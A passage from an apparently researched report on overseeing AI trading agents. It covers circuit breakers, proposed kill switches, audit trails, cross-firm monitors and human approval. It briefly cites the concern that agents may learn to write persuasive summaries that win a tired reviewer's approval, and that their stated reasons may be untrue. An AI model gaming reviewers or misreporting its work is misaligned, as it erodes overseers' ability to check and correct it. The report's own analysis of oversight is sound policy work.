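A halt also interrupts the feedback loop, since programs that sell after a fall have no new prices to react to. But it doesn't change g, the number that determines how much further selling each fall causes, unless buyers return or sellers reconsider. If the same programs come back with the same rules to an equally thin order book, the fall will resume. Nobody can assume that a 15-minute pause will make AI agents more careful, so someone has to correct their information or change their instructions during the halt.

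### March 2020 and January 2016

The American circuit breakers stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. All four halts were at the 7% level.

| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | Down 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

On three of the four days the market closed lower than where it had halted, so the halts did not stop the fall, though they were not meant to stop a fall with good reasons behind it. The index did not reach the 13% threshold on any of the four days, which is mildly encouraging, but nobody knows how far it would have fallen without the halts. A working group of exchanges and other market firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended, and it found no significant rush to sell beforehand. However, the exchanges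 were judging their own mechanism. More importantly, three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them about a second after it, which left hardly any time for a rush to develop.

China's circuit breaker, which took effect at the start of 2016, worked much worse. It used the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. A 5% move halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% and trading stopped. Within about seven minutes of the restart, the index was down 7%. On 7 January it reached 7% about two minutes after the restart, and the market closed less than half an hour after it had opened. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

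The thresholds were probably too close together. After the first halt, investors who wanted to sell that day knew that a further fall of 2 percentage points would end trading. In the United States, the index has to fall another 13 points after the first halt before the market closes for the day. The regulator acknowledged that the breaker had drawn prices towards the threshold. But investors had other reasons to sell that week. The currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. On 11 January, with no circuit breaker, the index closed down about 5% and did not go on to 7%. This is consistent with the view that the rule had made things worse, but one day is little evidence.

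### Does a halt make people sell sooner?

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) explains how an approaching halt can push prices down. In its model, optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy more shares. While the market is open, an optimist can keep the loan safe by selling a little after each fall. During a halt, nobody can trade, and a large fall could leave the loan unpaid. The optimists must therefore sell the shares they bought with borrowed money before the halt, and the price has to drop until the pessimists are willing to buy them.

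Investors in the model anticipate the lower closing price, so they pay less as the price approaches the threshold, which pushes the price closer to it. This is called the "magnet effect". The model also implies that a circuit breaker can make prices lower and more volatile earlier in the day, before they near the threshold.

In the main version of the model, the market closes for the rest of the day, so the model describes China's 7% rule better than a 15-minute halt, which borrowers can usually survive. The model also leaves out false news and programs that sell mechanically, which are two of the best reasons for having a halt. The paper therefore gives a convincing account of one harm from halts, but it doesn't show whether that harm exceeds the benefit in the kind of crash that automated systems cause.

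In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath studied real pauses in the trading of single shares. They used Nasdaq order data and a difference-in-differences design to separate the effect of a pause from that of the price move that triggered it. Pauses tended to break the price trend and helped prices reflect information, but volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices both rose afterwards. Traders also changed their behaviour when they expected a pause.

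These results are less contradictory than they look. If a share has fallen on a false report, it is better for the price to recover, even with volatility, than to stay wrong. But the wider gap costs investors who have to sell just after the pause. As a policy, I think a pause is worth having when the price is probably wrong, and much less so when bad news is true and everybody already knows it.

### Breeden's suggestion and what followed

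Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, has raised the possibility of a similar safeguard for AI. In her speech *Agents of change*, published on 30 June, Breeden (2026) acknowledged that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. But she warned that this could change quickly, and that agents that respond to the same triggers in the same way could make a stressed market more volatile. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action an agent takes.

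Breeden listed several remedies that the Bank's simulation work could explore. One is to build public aims into agents' objectives, for example by training an agent to weigh the damage from selling into a falling market. Another is a guardrail, like a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would "limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She asked whether such guardrails are needed but did not propose a design. Computer Weekly's headline, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, makes the idea sound more advanced than it was.

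The speech came during an argument with Parliament, whose Treasury Committee had accused the Bank and the FCA in January of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI. According to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, the Bank rejected this in April and said it would test for herding by AI agents, which could deepen sell-offs.

Since June, the Bank has said more about the danger than about the kill switch. In an article of 30 September, its governor, Andrew Bailey, called for rigorous testing before and after models go into use, followed by "credible points of intervention". *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (The National, 2026) quotes his view that regulation is not the right place to start. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) uses the stronger term "kill switch". The passages in The National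 are about AI models in general, so they are weak evidence that Bailey wants a switch for trading.

In November, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Two weeks later, the *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) called for strong access controls, monitoring and testing of AI agents, but its discussion of frontier AI does not mention a market-wide switch. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited and wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority.

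### All trading, or only AI agents?

A switch that stopped all trading would be the simpler kind, but for American shares it would largely duplicate the existing circuit breakers. It could be useful in markets that have no market-wide halt, or let an authority stop trading before prices fell by the 7% that triggers the breakers. But it would also stop people, and programs that were working properly, from buying when buyers were most needed.

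A switch for AI agents alone would leave those buyers in place, but it would remove any agents that were buying too. Whether it helped would depend on which side of the market the agents were on. If they account for a share s of the selling and a share q of the waiting bids, and a sale's effect on the price is inversely proportional to the bids, then

new g = old g × (1 − s) / (1 − q).

Suppose g is 0.6, so that an initial fall of 2% would end at 5%, and AI agents do half of the selling:

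| AI agents' share of the bids | g after the switch | Where the fall ends |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.38 | 3.2% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 5% |
| 60% | 0.75 | 8% |

The switch makes the crash worse whenever q is larger than s. An authority would need to know both figures at that moment, and they could differ between models. In Wang and Saxena's tests, DeepSeek sold after large falls if it was already losing money, while Gemini often bought.

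### Finding the agents

An exchange can't tell from an order to sell 300 shares whether an AI agent placed it. Business Quarter reports that financial firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Legal 500 reports that the FCA plans to work with industry and AI developers on a framework that covers agents' identity and authority, though mainly for agents that act for customers.

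Even with reliable labels, some orders would be hard to classify. A language model may choose which shares to trade while an ordinary algorithm places the orders, or a trader may click "approve" on everything an agent suggests. If a label allowed the exchange to shut a firm out in a crisis, firms would also have a reason to arrange their systems to avoid needing one.

If the supplier of a faulty model cut off access to it, there would be no need to label orders. But this would also stop the office work and customer service that depend on the model, and it would not affect firms that download open-weight models and run them on their own computers.

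### Who would press it

American law already lets the SEC suspend all stock trading for up to 90 days, provided it notifies the President and the President does not disapprove. This procedure may suit a war or a terrorist attack, but it may be too slow for an event like the Flash Crash, the sudden part of which took only minutes.

An automatic trigger would be fast enough, but no one can tell from prices whether a fall comes from faulty AI or from bad news. The firm that runs the model is more likely to know, and it has its own kill switch, but it can't see what other firms' agents are doing. A sensible approach would be a short automatic halt for everyone, during which a named authority decides which agents may return. The authority would need an agreement with its counterparts abroad, because many shares and futures trade in several countries and selling could move to markets that stayed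 open.

### Positions that agents can no longer hedge

Stopping an agent leaves its owner with whatever positions it held. Suppose an agent buys $10 million of shares and is due to sell $10 million of index futures, so that a general fall in the market would cost the owner little. If the agent is switched off after selling only $4 million of futures, the owner is exposed on the other $6 million, and a 5% fall would cost $300,000.

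On 24 August 2015, Limit Up-Limit Down paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Market makers in these funds normally protect themselves by trading the shares that the funds own. Many of those shares were paused or hard to price, so market makers became reluctant to buy the funds, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

An exception for orders that reduce an agent's risk would allow exactly the sales that the switch was supposed to stop, because an agent that owns shares reduces its risk by selling them. The authority could instead let a person at each firm take over the agent's positions and close them gradually. Firms would then have to keep traders who understand what the agent was doing and can reach its accounts within minutes, even if they bought the agent to reduce the number of traders they need.

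## Monitoring, records and the role of human supervisors

A trader who takes over an agent's positions during a crash has to find out quickly what the agent was doing, and a regulator will want to know the same months later. American and European rules already require detailed records of orders, but those records leave out the report or signal that caused an order. This gap also makes it harder to monitor many firms at once. Human supervisors can't make up for the missing information by watching more closely, because much of the chain of automated systems moves too fast for them and people tend to stop checking systems that are usually right.

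### What each system has to record

An audit trail is a time-stamped record from which an investigator can reconstruct the order of events across systems. To trace a trade back to a news item, every system in between has to keep six things:

| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The input exactly as received, with its identifier | The publisher corrects the article, and the investigator reads only the corrected version. |
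| The model, its version and its instructions | The supplier updates the model, and nobody can repeat the old behaviour. |
| The decision and the checks it passed | Nobody can tell whether the program acted on a signal or ignored it. |
| The order or other output, with its own identifier | Nobody can match it with the next system's input. |
| The time | Nobody can establish which event came first. |
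| The identity of the system, its owner and anyone who approved the action | A firm with 30 trading programs does not know which one acted. |

If a decision is missing from the records and the program follows a fixed formula, an investigator can often run the formula again to recover it. But a language model may answer the same question differently each time. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's precise response as irreproducible, so the firm has to store the response.

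The reasons a model gives for its decisions are harder to use. At a February meeting of financial firms, technology companies and officials, one member thought that tracking a language model's reasoning could help to assess how its decisions had evolved (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). Reed and colleagues are more sceptical, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that need not be true. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends comparing an agent's account of its work with the raw log of its actions.

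An investigator can also test the cause directly by rerunning the decision many times with and without the headline. If the agent sells in 92 of 100 runs with the headline and in 5 of 100 without it, the headline was very probably the cause, whatever reasons the agent gave. This test needs the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn. It also needs a reliable log, so a separate program should write the log where the agent cannot change it.

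### Order records in America and Europe

After the 2010 Flash Crash, American regulators took almost five months to publish their full account. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020. The system gives each order an identifier and tracks it from one broker or exchange to the next, through every change, cancellation and trade. It covers shares and share options but not futures, where the 2010 fall began, so investigators of a similar crash would still need a second set of records.

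When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it estimated that the system would cost about $2.4 billion to set up and $1.7 billion a year to run, with most of the cost falling on the firms that report to it. The central database alone had a budget of about $250 million for 2025. In July 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's approval of how exchanges and brokers would share the cost. A database of every investor's trades is also an attractive target for hackers. Partly for that reason, the SEC had already let brokers stop reporting most customers' names, addresses and years of birth.

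The European Union has no single database of this kind. Exchanges keep order records for at least five years and hand them to regulators on request, while firms report completed trades by the end of the next working day. These records identify who made the investment decision and who carried it out. If an algorithm did either, the firm enters a code unique to that algorithm. The American system does not require such a code.

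Both systems also limit how far a firm's clock may differ from official time. The European figures below come from a standard that took effect in 2018:

| Clock | Largest permitted difference |
|---|---|
| American exchanges | 0.1 milliseconds |
| American brokers' automated systems | 50 milliseconds |
| European high-frequency traders | 0.1 milliseconds |
| Most other European trading algorithms | 1 millisecond |
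| European traders who deal by voice | 1 second |

If two clocks may be wrong by d₁ and d₂, an investigator can be sure which of two events came first only if their recorded times satisfy

|t₁ − t₂| > d₁ + d₂.

Events at two American brokers have to be more than 100 milliseconds apart for the brokers' clocks to show reliably which came first. In the first Norvale example, the market makers reacted only 20 milliseconds after the earnings figure was extracted. An exchange's own records would show the order in which messages reached it, but the brokers' clocks might not show who had decided first.

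### From a wrong headline to a trade

Suppose a company called Norvale announces a cut in its debt forecast, which is good news. A news service's software shortens this to "Norvale cuts forecast", which sounds like bad news about profits.

| Time | What happens | In the official order records? |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00:00.000 | Norvale publishes its announcement. | No |
| 11:00:00.150 | The news service sends out the wrong headline. | No |
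| 11:00:00.190 | An analytics program gives the headline a score of −0.8. | No |
| 11:00:00.195 | A trading algorithm receives the score and decides to sell. | No |
| 11:00:00.196 | The firm creates an order for 15,000 shares. | Yes |
| 11:00:00.198 | The exchange fills the order. | Yes |
| 11:04:00 | The news service corrects its headline. | No |

An investigator who starts from the trade can find the order, the broker and the account in the official records. In Europe she can also find the algorithm's code. For anything earlier she has to ask the firm, whose log contains a score of −0.8 for Norvale but no identifier for the article behind it. The analytics provider sent three scores for Norvale in that second. The news service has since replaced the wrong headline, so all three articles now look accurate, and no record links the score to the headline that produced it.

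Time stamps might even show events in the wrong order, because the clock rules do not cover the news service. If its clock runs 200 milliseconds fast, the service records the headline at 11:00:00.350, after the sale that the headline caused.

A technically simple remedy is to give each message an identifier and have each system record the identifiers of the inputs it used. If a score's record includes a headline's identifier, the score must have come after the headline, even if the clocks disagree. Regulators could add one field to the order record for the signal's identifier and leave the full text with the firm and the news service. For an agent that makes 5,000 decisions a day, each needing 20 kilobytes of text, the firm would store only 100 megabytes a day.

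However, some orders have no single cause. A program may combine hundreds of prices and scores, each with a small effect, so the firm would have to keep a snapshot of all of them. Firms also regard their choice of data as a trade secret, which is a good reason to keep those details out of a central database.

Reed and colleagues point out that firms have a reason to keep few records, since careful monitoring produces evidence against them and poor records let them plead ignorance. Voluntary logging will therefore probably be weakest where investigators need it most. The EU's AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep logs, but its list of high-risk uses covers credit scoring but not trading. In Britain, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA found that some firms had no structured approach to testing and governance, which left gaps in their documentation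 and in what an auditor could check.

### Identifying the agent and its authority

A useful record of an agent's order includes whom the agent represents and what it may do. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, recommends minimum conditions for agents that act for consumers. These include a link to an established identity and a verifiable mandate that sets out what the agent may do, within what limits, and how the customer can revoke the mandate. Mills also wants the FCA to define how firms should prove what an agent did and that their controls worked.

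An order might carry a record that agent 12 acts for customer 4471, runs version 3.2 of a named model and may sell up to $5,000 of shares a day. The broker's software could then reject an order to sell $8,000 worth, even if the customer's account held enough shares. If the model's supplier later found a fault in version 3.2, the broker could find every agent that used it.

The European algorithm code distinguishes one trading strategy from another within a firm, but it stays the same when an agent's notes change how the agent behaves. The record therefore also needs a copy of the notes as they stood at the time of the decision. Agents can also recruit other agents, as Reed and colleagues explain. If a customer's agent buys shares because a research agent relied on a fake article, a record of the customer's agent alone would lead an investigator to look for the fault in the wrong place.

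Of several ways to develop common standards, Mills prefers building them into Open Finance, the FCA's programme for sharing customers' financial data between firms. He concedes that agents may spread before those standards are ready. Mondaq's *FCA's Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* points out that the review is not meant to cover wholesale markets, where banks and funds trade with one another. Something like a customer's mandate could work there, but large firms trade faster and have more reason to keep their methods secret.

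### Watching many firms at once

Brokers report to the American audit trail by 8 a.m. on the next trading day, which is too late to stop anything. Exchanges watch their own markets live, and a firm can watch its own systems, but cross-firm monitoring needs data from all of them at once. It could use measures such as these:

| Measure | Possible trigger for an alert | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
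| Firms selling the same share within one second | Many more than usual | Real bad news |
| Shares that buyers want near the best price | Half of them disappear in ten seconds | A scheduled announcement is due |
| Orders cancelled for each trade | Ten times the normal number | Prices are changing quickly |
| Orders that trace back to one source or model | One unconfirmed report explains most of the selling | Only the company knew the fact |

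The difficulty is choosing how much agreement between firms counts as unusual. Suppose that 40 firms trade Norvale's shares and that each is equally likely to buy or sell. If x of them sell and the average correlation between their decisions is r, the distance from the average in standard deviations is

z = (x − 20) / √(10 × (1 + 39r)).

When 34 firms sell, the z-score is 4.4 if the firms' decisions are uncorrelated (r = 0), but only 2 if r is 0.1. A monitor that assumes firms act independently would therefore raise an alarm after almost every important news item, while one that allows for ordinary correlation might not raise one even when 34 firms sold on a false report.

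The last measure in the table could distinguish 34 firms that used one unconfirmed headline from 34 that used several independent sources. But it requires a link between signals and orders, which the official records lack.

Monitoring across firms also helps with slower problems. Mills warns that an update to a widely used model may produce changes too small for any one firm to act on. Suppose 50 firms each make 400 decisions with the same model, and an update raises its error rate from 1% to 1.5%. Each firm expects six errors instead of four, which could easily be chance. Together, the firms expect 300 instead of 200, an increase of about seven standard deviations if the errors are independent. The regulator can find this pattern only if firms recognise their errors and report them in the same format.

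Mills therefore recommends what he calls an agentic supervisory model, in which the FCA's own AI tools would monitor outcomes across firms in near real time. The tools would search order and transaction data for market abuse, compare complaints and prices, and check whether firms depend on the same models or suppliers. They could also draft requests to firms and suggest action, but human supervisors would still make the decisions. Reed and colleagues support this approach because reviews after the event come too late and an agent's past breaches are a poor guide to what it will do next.

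The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA is developing one such tool, a "market first responder" agent to supervise around 9,000 small wholesale firms that report transactions. The FCA is also building six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work.

If regulators use the same few language models as the firms they watch, their monitors may share the firms' mistakes, like the two programs that relied on one word list. A monitor with this problem can still score well overall. Suppose it catches 84 of 100 false headlines in a test. A firm's agent would have rejected 80 of the 100 without help, and the monitor catches 78 of those. It catches only 6 of the 20 that the agent would have accepted, or 30% of the cases where it is needed. Supervisors should therefore test a monitor on the cases that the watched systems get wrong.

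Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators may lack the expertise to do the analysis and might have to require the large AI companies to do it. Those companies know their models best, but they would be judging their own products. Microsoft funded the research, which is a reason to treat this suggestion with some caution. The regulator would still need to check the analysis independently, even if the supplier did most of the work.

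Watching only the final output may not be enough either. One member of the Bank of England's consortium thought errors could become so hard to detect that firms would have to monitor each component of a system in real time. In the case of the wrong headline, a check on the news service's software could compare the short version with the full announcement, but the resulting sell order would look like any other.

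### Reporting near misses

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, set out the regulator's plan to collect reports of near misses in a speech on 19 October, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). Legal 500 reports that the existing incident rules will extend to near misses, while The Paypers reports that firms' incident reporting must extend to them. Legal 500's wording sounds like a settled change to the rules, and The Paypers' sounds more like an instruction to firms.

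Either way, the benefit depends on what counts as a near miss. A firm could report every case in which a control outside an agent stopped an order above a certain size. It could also report trades based on news that the publisher later corrected, even if the trades made money. To cover the original Norvale case, firms would also have to report trades after which the price moved sharply and then recovered within minutes.

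Near misses are valuable because serious failures are too rare to provide good statistics. If a type of agent causes one serious failure a year on average, two in one year could easily be chance. But if it also causes 50 near misses a year on average, a year with 100 is about seven standard deviations above the average, and almost certainly means that something has changed. Near misses are a useful guide to serious failures only if the two have similar causes. Knight Capital's accident with test data in 2011 was a warning of this kind, but the firm repaired only the system involved.

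Firms will not report much if each report invites a penalty. American aviation deals with this through a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA is not the regulator, it removes names from the reports, and pilots who report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The FCA would both receive the reports and decide whether to fine the firm. It could reduce this conflict by promising not to punish firms that promptly report a near miss, except in cases of serious negligence or deliberate misconduct.

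### Approving, watching and setting limits

Mills describes five roles for people as AI takes on more of the work. An operator uses AI as a tool, a collaborator plans and acts with it, and a consultant takes its recommendations but makes the decision. An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared, and an observer lets it act within agreed limits and monitors the results. The observer's role combines two kinds of control that fail for different reasons, so it is useful to separate them:

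| What the person does | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | A few important decisions | The person approves out of habit. |
| Watches and can intervene | Problems that develop over minutes or days | The person notices too late. |
| Sets limits in advance | Fast, frequent actions | The limits miss mistakes that nobody foresaw. |

Approving each action quickly uses up the reviewer's time, although it seems the safest option. If an agent proposes 600 trades a day and a careful review takes four minutes, the firm needs 40 hours of review a day. One person with seven hours has 42 seconds for each trade. If one trade in 10,000 contains a serious mistake, she will see one about every three weeks and spend the rest of her time approving sound proposals.

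Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes this worse. In a flight-simulation experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, people with a computer aid were more likely than people without one to miss events that the aid failed to flag. They also followed wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. One example in finance is the Citigroup trader who overrode more than 600 soft warnings without scrolling through them.

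Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem grows over time because people who supervise a system no longer practise the skills they need to catch its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this point in 1983, calling it an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues also claim, more speculatively, that if developers treat a tired reviewer's approvals as evidence of success during training, an agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. This seems less likely for an agent that learns only from trading profits, since a persuasive summary does not change the price.

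The article by Mitchell and colleagues is a position paper, and much of its recent evidence comes from programmers and chatbot users, not traders. A critic could object that people will learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks permission to act, often as one step in a plan already under way. That difference is real, but it does not show how quickly traders lose their skills or how many mistakes they would miss.

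Some remedies are easy to try. The reviewer can record what she would do before seeing the agent's proposal, so that its answer doesn't influence hers. The firm can insert proposals with known mistakes and count how many she catches, provided a separate control stops any she approves. It can also check whether she spends more time on complicated trades than on simple ones. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such measurements are a form of workplace surveillance, and a reviewer who knows the firm is timing her may simply wait before clicking.

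**Watching with the power to intervene** avoids constant requests, but the watcher has to notice a rare problem, understand it and act. In the first Norvale example, the price reached its low within two seconds, and the trader shut off the algorithm after 25 seconds. Knight Capital lost about $10 million for each minute it hesitated. Members of the Bank of England's consortium worried that AI agents could leave people even less time to escalate a problem and decide what to do.

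Human supervision works better for slow problems, such as an agent that builds up a larger position every day or a news feed whose scores gradually become more negative. The supervisor still needs live access to the logs and clear authority to suspend the system, both of which Reed and colleagues consider part of effective oversight. The FCA found that some firms had deployed AI tools with no clear route for raising a concern, according to National Law Review. Regular practice in trading without the agent would also help, because someone who has not placed an order for a year will struggle to take over during a crash.

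**Setting limits in advance** lets a person decide calmly, and software then applies the decision as fast as the agent acts. Of the three roles, only this one can control a sale in the first milliseconds after a headline. It also fits Breeden's view that a person cannot realistically oversee every action. But a limit reflects what its author expected, as Citigroup's outdated suspension threshold did, so someone has to review both the limits and the agent's results on fixed dates.

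### Which decisions can wait for a person

Human approval is worth its cost when

p × c × L > D + w,

where p is the probability of a serious mistake, c is the chance that the reviewer catches it, L is the loss that this would prevent, D is the cost of the delay and w is the cost of the reviewer's time.

Suppose a fund wants to sell $50 million of shares over a day. The order has a 0.5% chance of containing a serious mistake, a human reviewer would catch 60% of such mistakes, and each one caught would save $2 million. Review is therefore worth $6,000 on average. If a five-minute delay costs $1,500 and the reviewer's time costs $100, review is clearly worthwhile. For a small trade made in response to a headline, catching a mistake might save only $20,000. At the same rates, review would be worth $60, far less than the $4,000 that a 30-second delay could cost in the earlier example.

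The two decisions also affect each other, because requiring approval for every trade can make reviewing the large ones no longer worth the cost. If the fund sends every small trade to the same reviewer and her detection rate falls from 60% to 10%, reviewing the $50 million sale is worth only $1,000, less than its cost of $1,600.

Large size and irreversibility both raise L, and a slow decision keeps D low. A company cannot call back a published report, and a firm cannot undo a trade just because its software made a mistake. Several decisions in the chain leave enough time for a person:

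| Decision | Time available | Should a person approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a company's results | Hours or days | Yes |
| Connect a new data feed or model version | Days | Yes |
| Begin a very large sale | Minutes or hours | Yes |
| Raise a hard limit | Minutes or hours | Yes, someone outside the trading desk |
| Send out a surprising earnings figure | Seconds or minutes | Only if an automatic check finds a likely error |
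| Sell after a headline | Milliseconds or seconds | No; use automatic checks and a small maximum size |
| Change a market maker's prices | Milliseconds or less | No |
| Stop a faulty system | Milliseconds or seconds | No |
| Restart it | Minutes or hours | Yes |

Stopping and restarting need different rules because a mistaken stop usually costs less than letting a faulty system trade. An automatic control should be able to stop a system at once, but a person should find out what went wrong before it starts again. The person who approves the restart should not be someone whose bonus depends on the trade.

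For a large sale, approval at the start isn't always enough. In May 2010, a person could reasonably have approved the sale of 75,000 futures contracts without expecting the program to finish in about 20 minutes. The approval should include a planned speed. If heavy trading volume makes the program sell much faster than that, it should pause and wait for new approval.

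## Who answers for harm that passes through several systems

Good records can show which headline led to which trade, but they don't settle who should pay for the damage. A news agency was at fault for publishing a false press release about the French construction company Vinci, and Citigroup was at fault for selling far too many shares in 2022. In the invented Norvale case, every company followed its own rules and investors still lost money. The law can deal with a publisher that fails to check its facts or a trading firm that fails to control its orders, but it is much less able to deal with harm that arises between systems that all worked as intended.

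### The false Vinci press release

On 22 November 2016, the Paris office of Bloomberg News received an email that claimed to come from Vinci. It falsely announced that the company had found serious irregularities in its accounts, made a loss and dismissed its finance director. Two journalists on the "Speed Desk", which turns announcements into one-line headlines for Bloomberg's terminals, published the first headline 64 seconds later.

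The French markets regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), investigated. The times below come from the AMF's *Décision n° 18 du 11 décembre 2019* (2019) and from the ruling on Bloomberg's appeal, *Arrêt du 16 septembre 2021* (2021), by the Cour d'appel de Paris.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16:05 | The forged release arrives. |
| 16:06:04 | Bloomberg publishes the first of ten headlines. The last goes out by 16:07. |
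| 16:08 | A colleague who used to cover Vinci warns the journalists that a forger had already impersonated the company in 2014. He also finds that the web domain in the release is wrong. |
| 16:10 | Vinci's real spokesman denies the story by phone. |
| 16:14:07 | Bloomberg begins to delete and correct the headlines. Vinci's shares have fallen by as much as 18.28%. |
| 16:27 | A second forged email arrives, posing as Vinci's denial. |
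| 17:02 | Vinci publishes its real denial. |
| Close | The shares end the day down 3.78%. |

The exchange's automatic halt worked but did not prevent the fall. It stopped trading in Vinci three times, twice as the price fell and once as it rose (AMF, 2017). The AMF asked the exchange to halt trading sooner after a large move and to set a minimum length for halts, so that traders would have time to check the news.

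Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, spreading false information that distorts a share price counts as manipulation if the publisher knew or should have known it was false. The AMF accepted that Bloomberg had neither profited nor meant to mislead, but found that it should have known the information was false. Nobody can read and check 590 words in about a minute, and news this serious, sent during trading hours, called for extra care.

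Bloomberg blamed its journalists for ignoring a tool that marked emails from unknown senders in red. The AMF found that the tool recognised only eight of the 40 companies in France's main share index, and Vinci was not one of them. Genuine announcements from the other 32 therefore set off the same warning. Journalists could dismiss it with one click, much as traders at Citigroup could override the soft blocks.

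In December 2019 the AMF fined Bloomberg €5 million, out of a possible €100 million.

### Bloomberg's defence and the appeals

Bloomberg said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud. The forger had copied Vinci's website, named its real spokesman beside a false phone number, and written a text similar to the one the American company WorldCom used to announce its accounting scandal in 2002. When the journalists rang the number in the release, somebody told them it was genuine.

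Bloomberg also argued that the regulation does not cover journalists who act in good faith, unless they profit from a false report or intend to mislead the market. It said it could not have broken a binding code for journalists because France has none. It added that no law made a news company answer for employees who ignored its procedures, and that heavy fines would lead financial journalists to censor themselves.

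The Cour d'appel de Paris rejected these arguments. The regulation requires judges to take press freedom into account, but it does not exempt journalists. Professional charters and Bloomberg's own handbook required them to verify a release first, and more serious claims need a firmer basis. The court also pointed to wording that should have raised doubts, such as the statement that Vinci's management was "very shocked". Bloomberg was responsible as the publisher because the headlines appeared on its own terminals. But the court lowered the fine to €3 million because Bloomberg's quick correction had helped the price recover. The Cour de cassation's *Freedom of the press and the protection of financial markets* (2024), a ruling by France's highest civil court, upheld that amount.

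The finding of fault seems right, because checking would have been quick. Once the journalists had doubts, they reached the real spokesman in about two minutes, and looking at Vinci's official website would have taken less time. The credit for speed is more generous, since Bloomberg took another four minutes to publish a correction after the spokesman's denial. Still, it was the first news organisation to expose the hoax, as RCFP (2021), an American press-freedom group, noted in a letter supporting Bloomberg. RCFP also objected that the AMF had pursued Bloomberg alone. The AMF found that other outlets had contributed to the fall, though less than Bloomberg had. The police never identified the forger.

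Trading algorithms play no part in the AMF's decision, and the appeal court's reasoning does not rely on them either. The AMF refers only to investors who sold because of the headlines and lost €6.5 million. Some of them may have been firms whose programs sold within a second on a single unconfirmed report. That would not affect whether Bloomberg deserved a fine, but if those firms had sued Bloomberg for damages, a court might well have asked whether they shared the blame. The fine went to the French state, so it did not compensate anyone.

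The court's reasoning would probably also apply to an agency that used software to write its headlines. The regulation covers companies as well as people, and the court treated Bloomberg as the publisher because of where the headlines appeared. A program that published in 64 milliseconds would have left even less time for checks.

### Why a firm answers for an algorithm it bought

ESMA holds a trading firm fully responsible for an algorithm even if a supplier built it. The firm keeps the profits and decides what the algorithm trades, how much money it controls and which limits apply. If the firm could pass its legal duties to a supplier by contract, it would have less reason to test the product or fit a kill switch, and the regulator might have no power over the supplier.

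A firm that is responsible to the regulator can still seek to recover money from its supplier, but contracts often limit the amount. Suppose a firm pays $200,000 a year for an algorithm, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. If a fault in the algorithm costs the firm $5 million, it can recover at most 4% of its loss.

A firm that can't inspect a supplier's language model should still answer for harm its orders cause, because it can cap those orders without understanding the model. The firm's inability to inspect the model is a good reason to give suppliers duties of their own as well.

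The principle fits private investors less well. A Robinhood customer who connects an AI agent to a brokerage account has chosen the agent and given it money, much as a trading firm would. But a customer with $1,000 can't test a model or pay for the damage from a market disruption. The broker is the only regulated firm in this arrangement that sees every order.

Trading firms also have a stronger motive for care than publishers do, because they bear much of the damage when their own systems fail. Knight Capital's trading loss was about 38 times its penalty, whereas Bloomberg lost nothing on Vinci's shares. Fines and lawsuits therefore matter more for publishers, which otherwise risk only their reputation in the market.

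### Duties that attach to a named person

A fine on a company may change little for the people who ran the system. Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, introduced for banks in 2016 and later extended to most other financial firms, also makes individuals responsible. The regulator approves each senior manager, and a written statement sets out what that person is in charge of. The regulator can then penalise the manager if it shows that

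- the firm broke a rule,
- the manager was responsible for that part of the business, and
- the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

Managers do not automatically answer for everything that goes wrong. A manager who commissioned tests, acted on the results and set sensible limits has a good defence, even if the algorithm later fails. The certification rules, which the government proposed to loosen in 2025, also cover employees below the managers. They require the firm to confirm each year that certain employees, including those who approve trading algorithms, are fit for their jobs.

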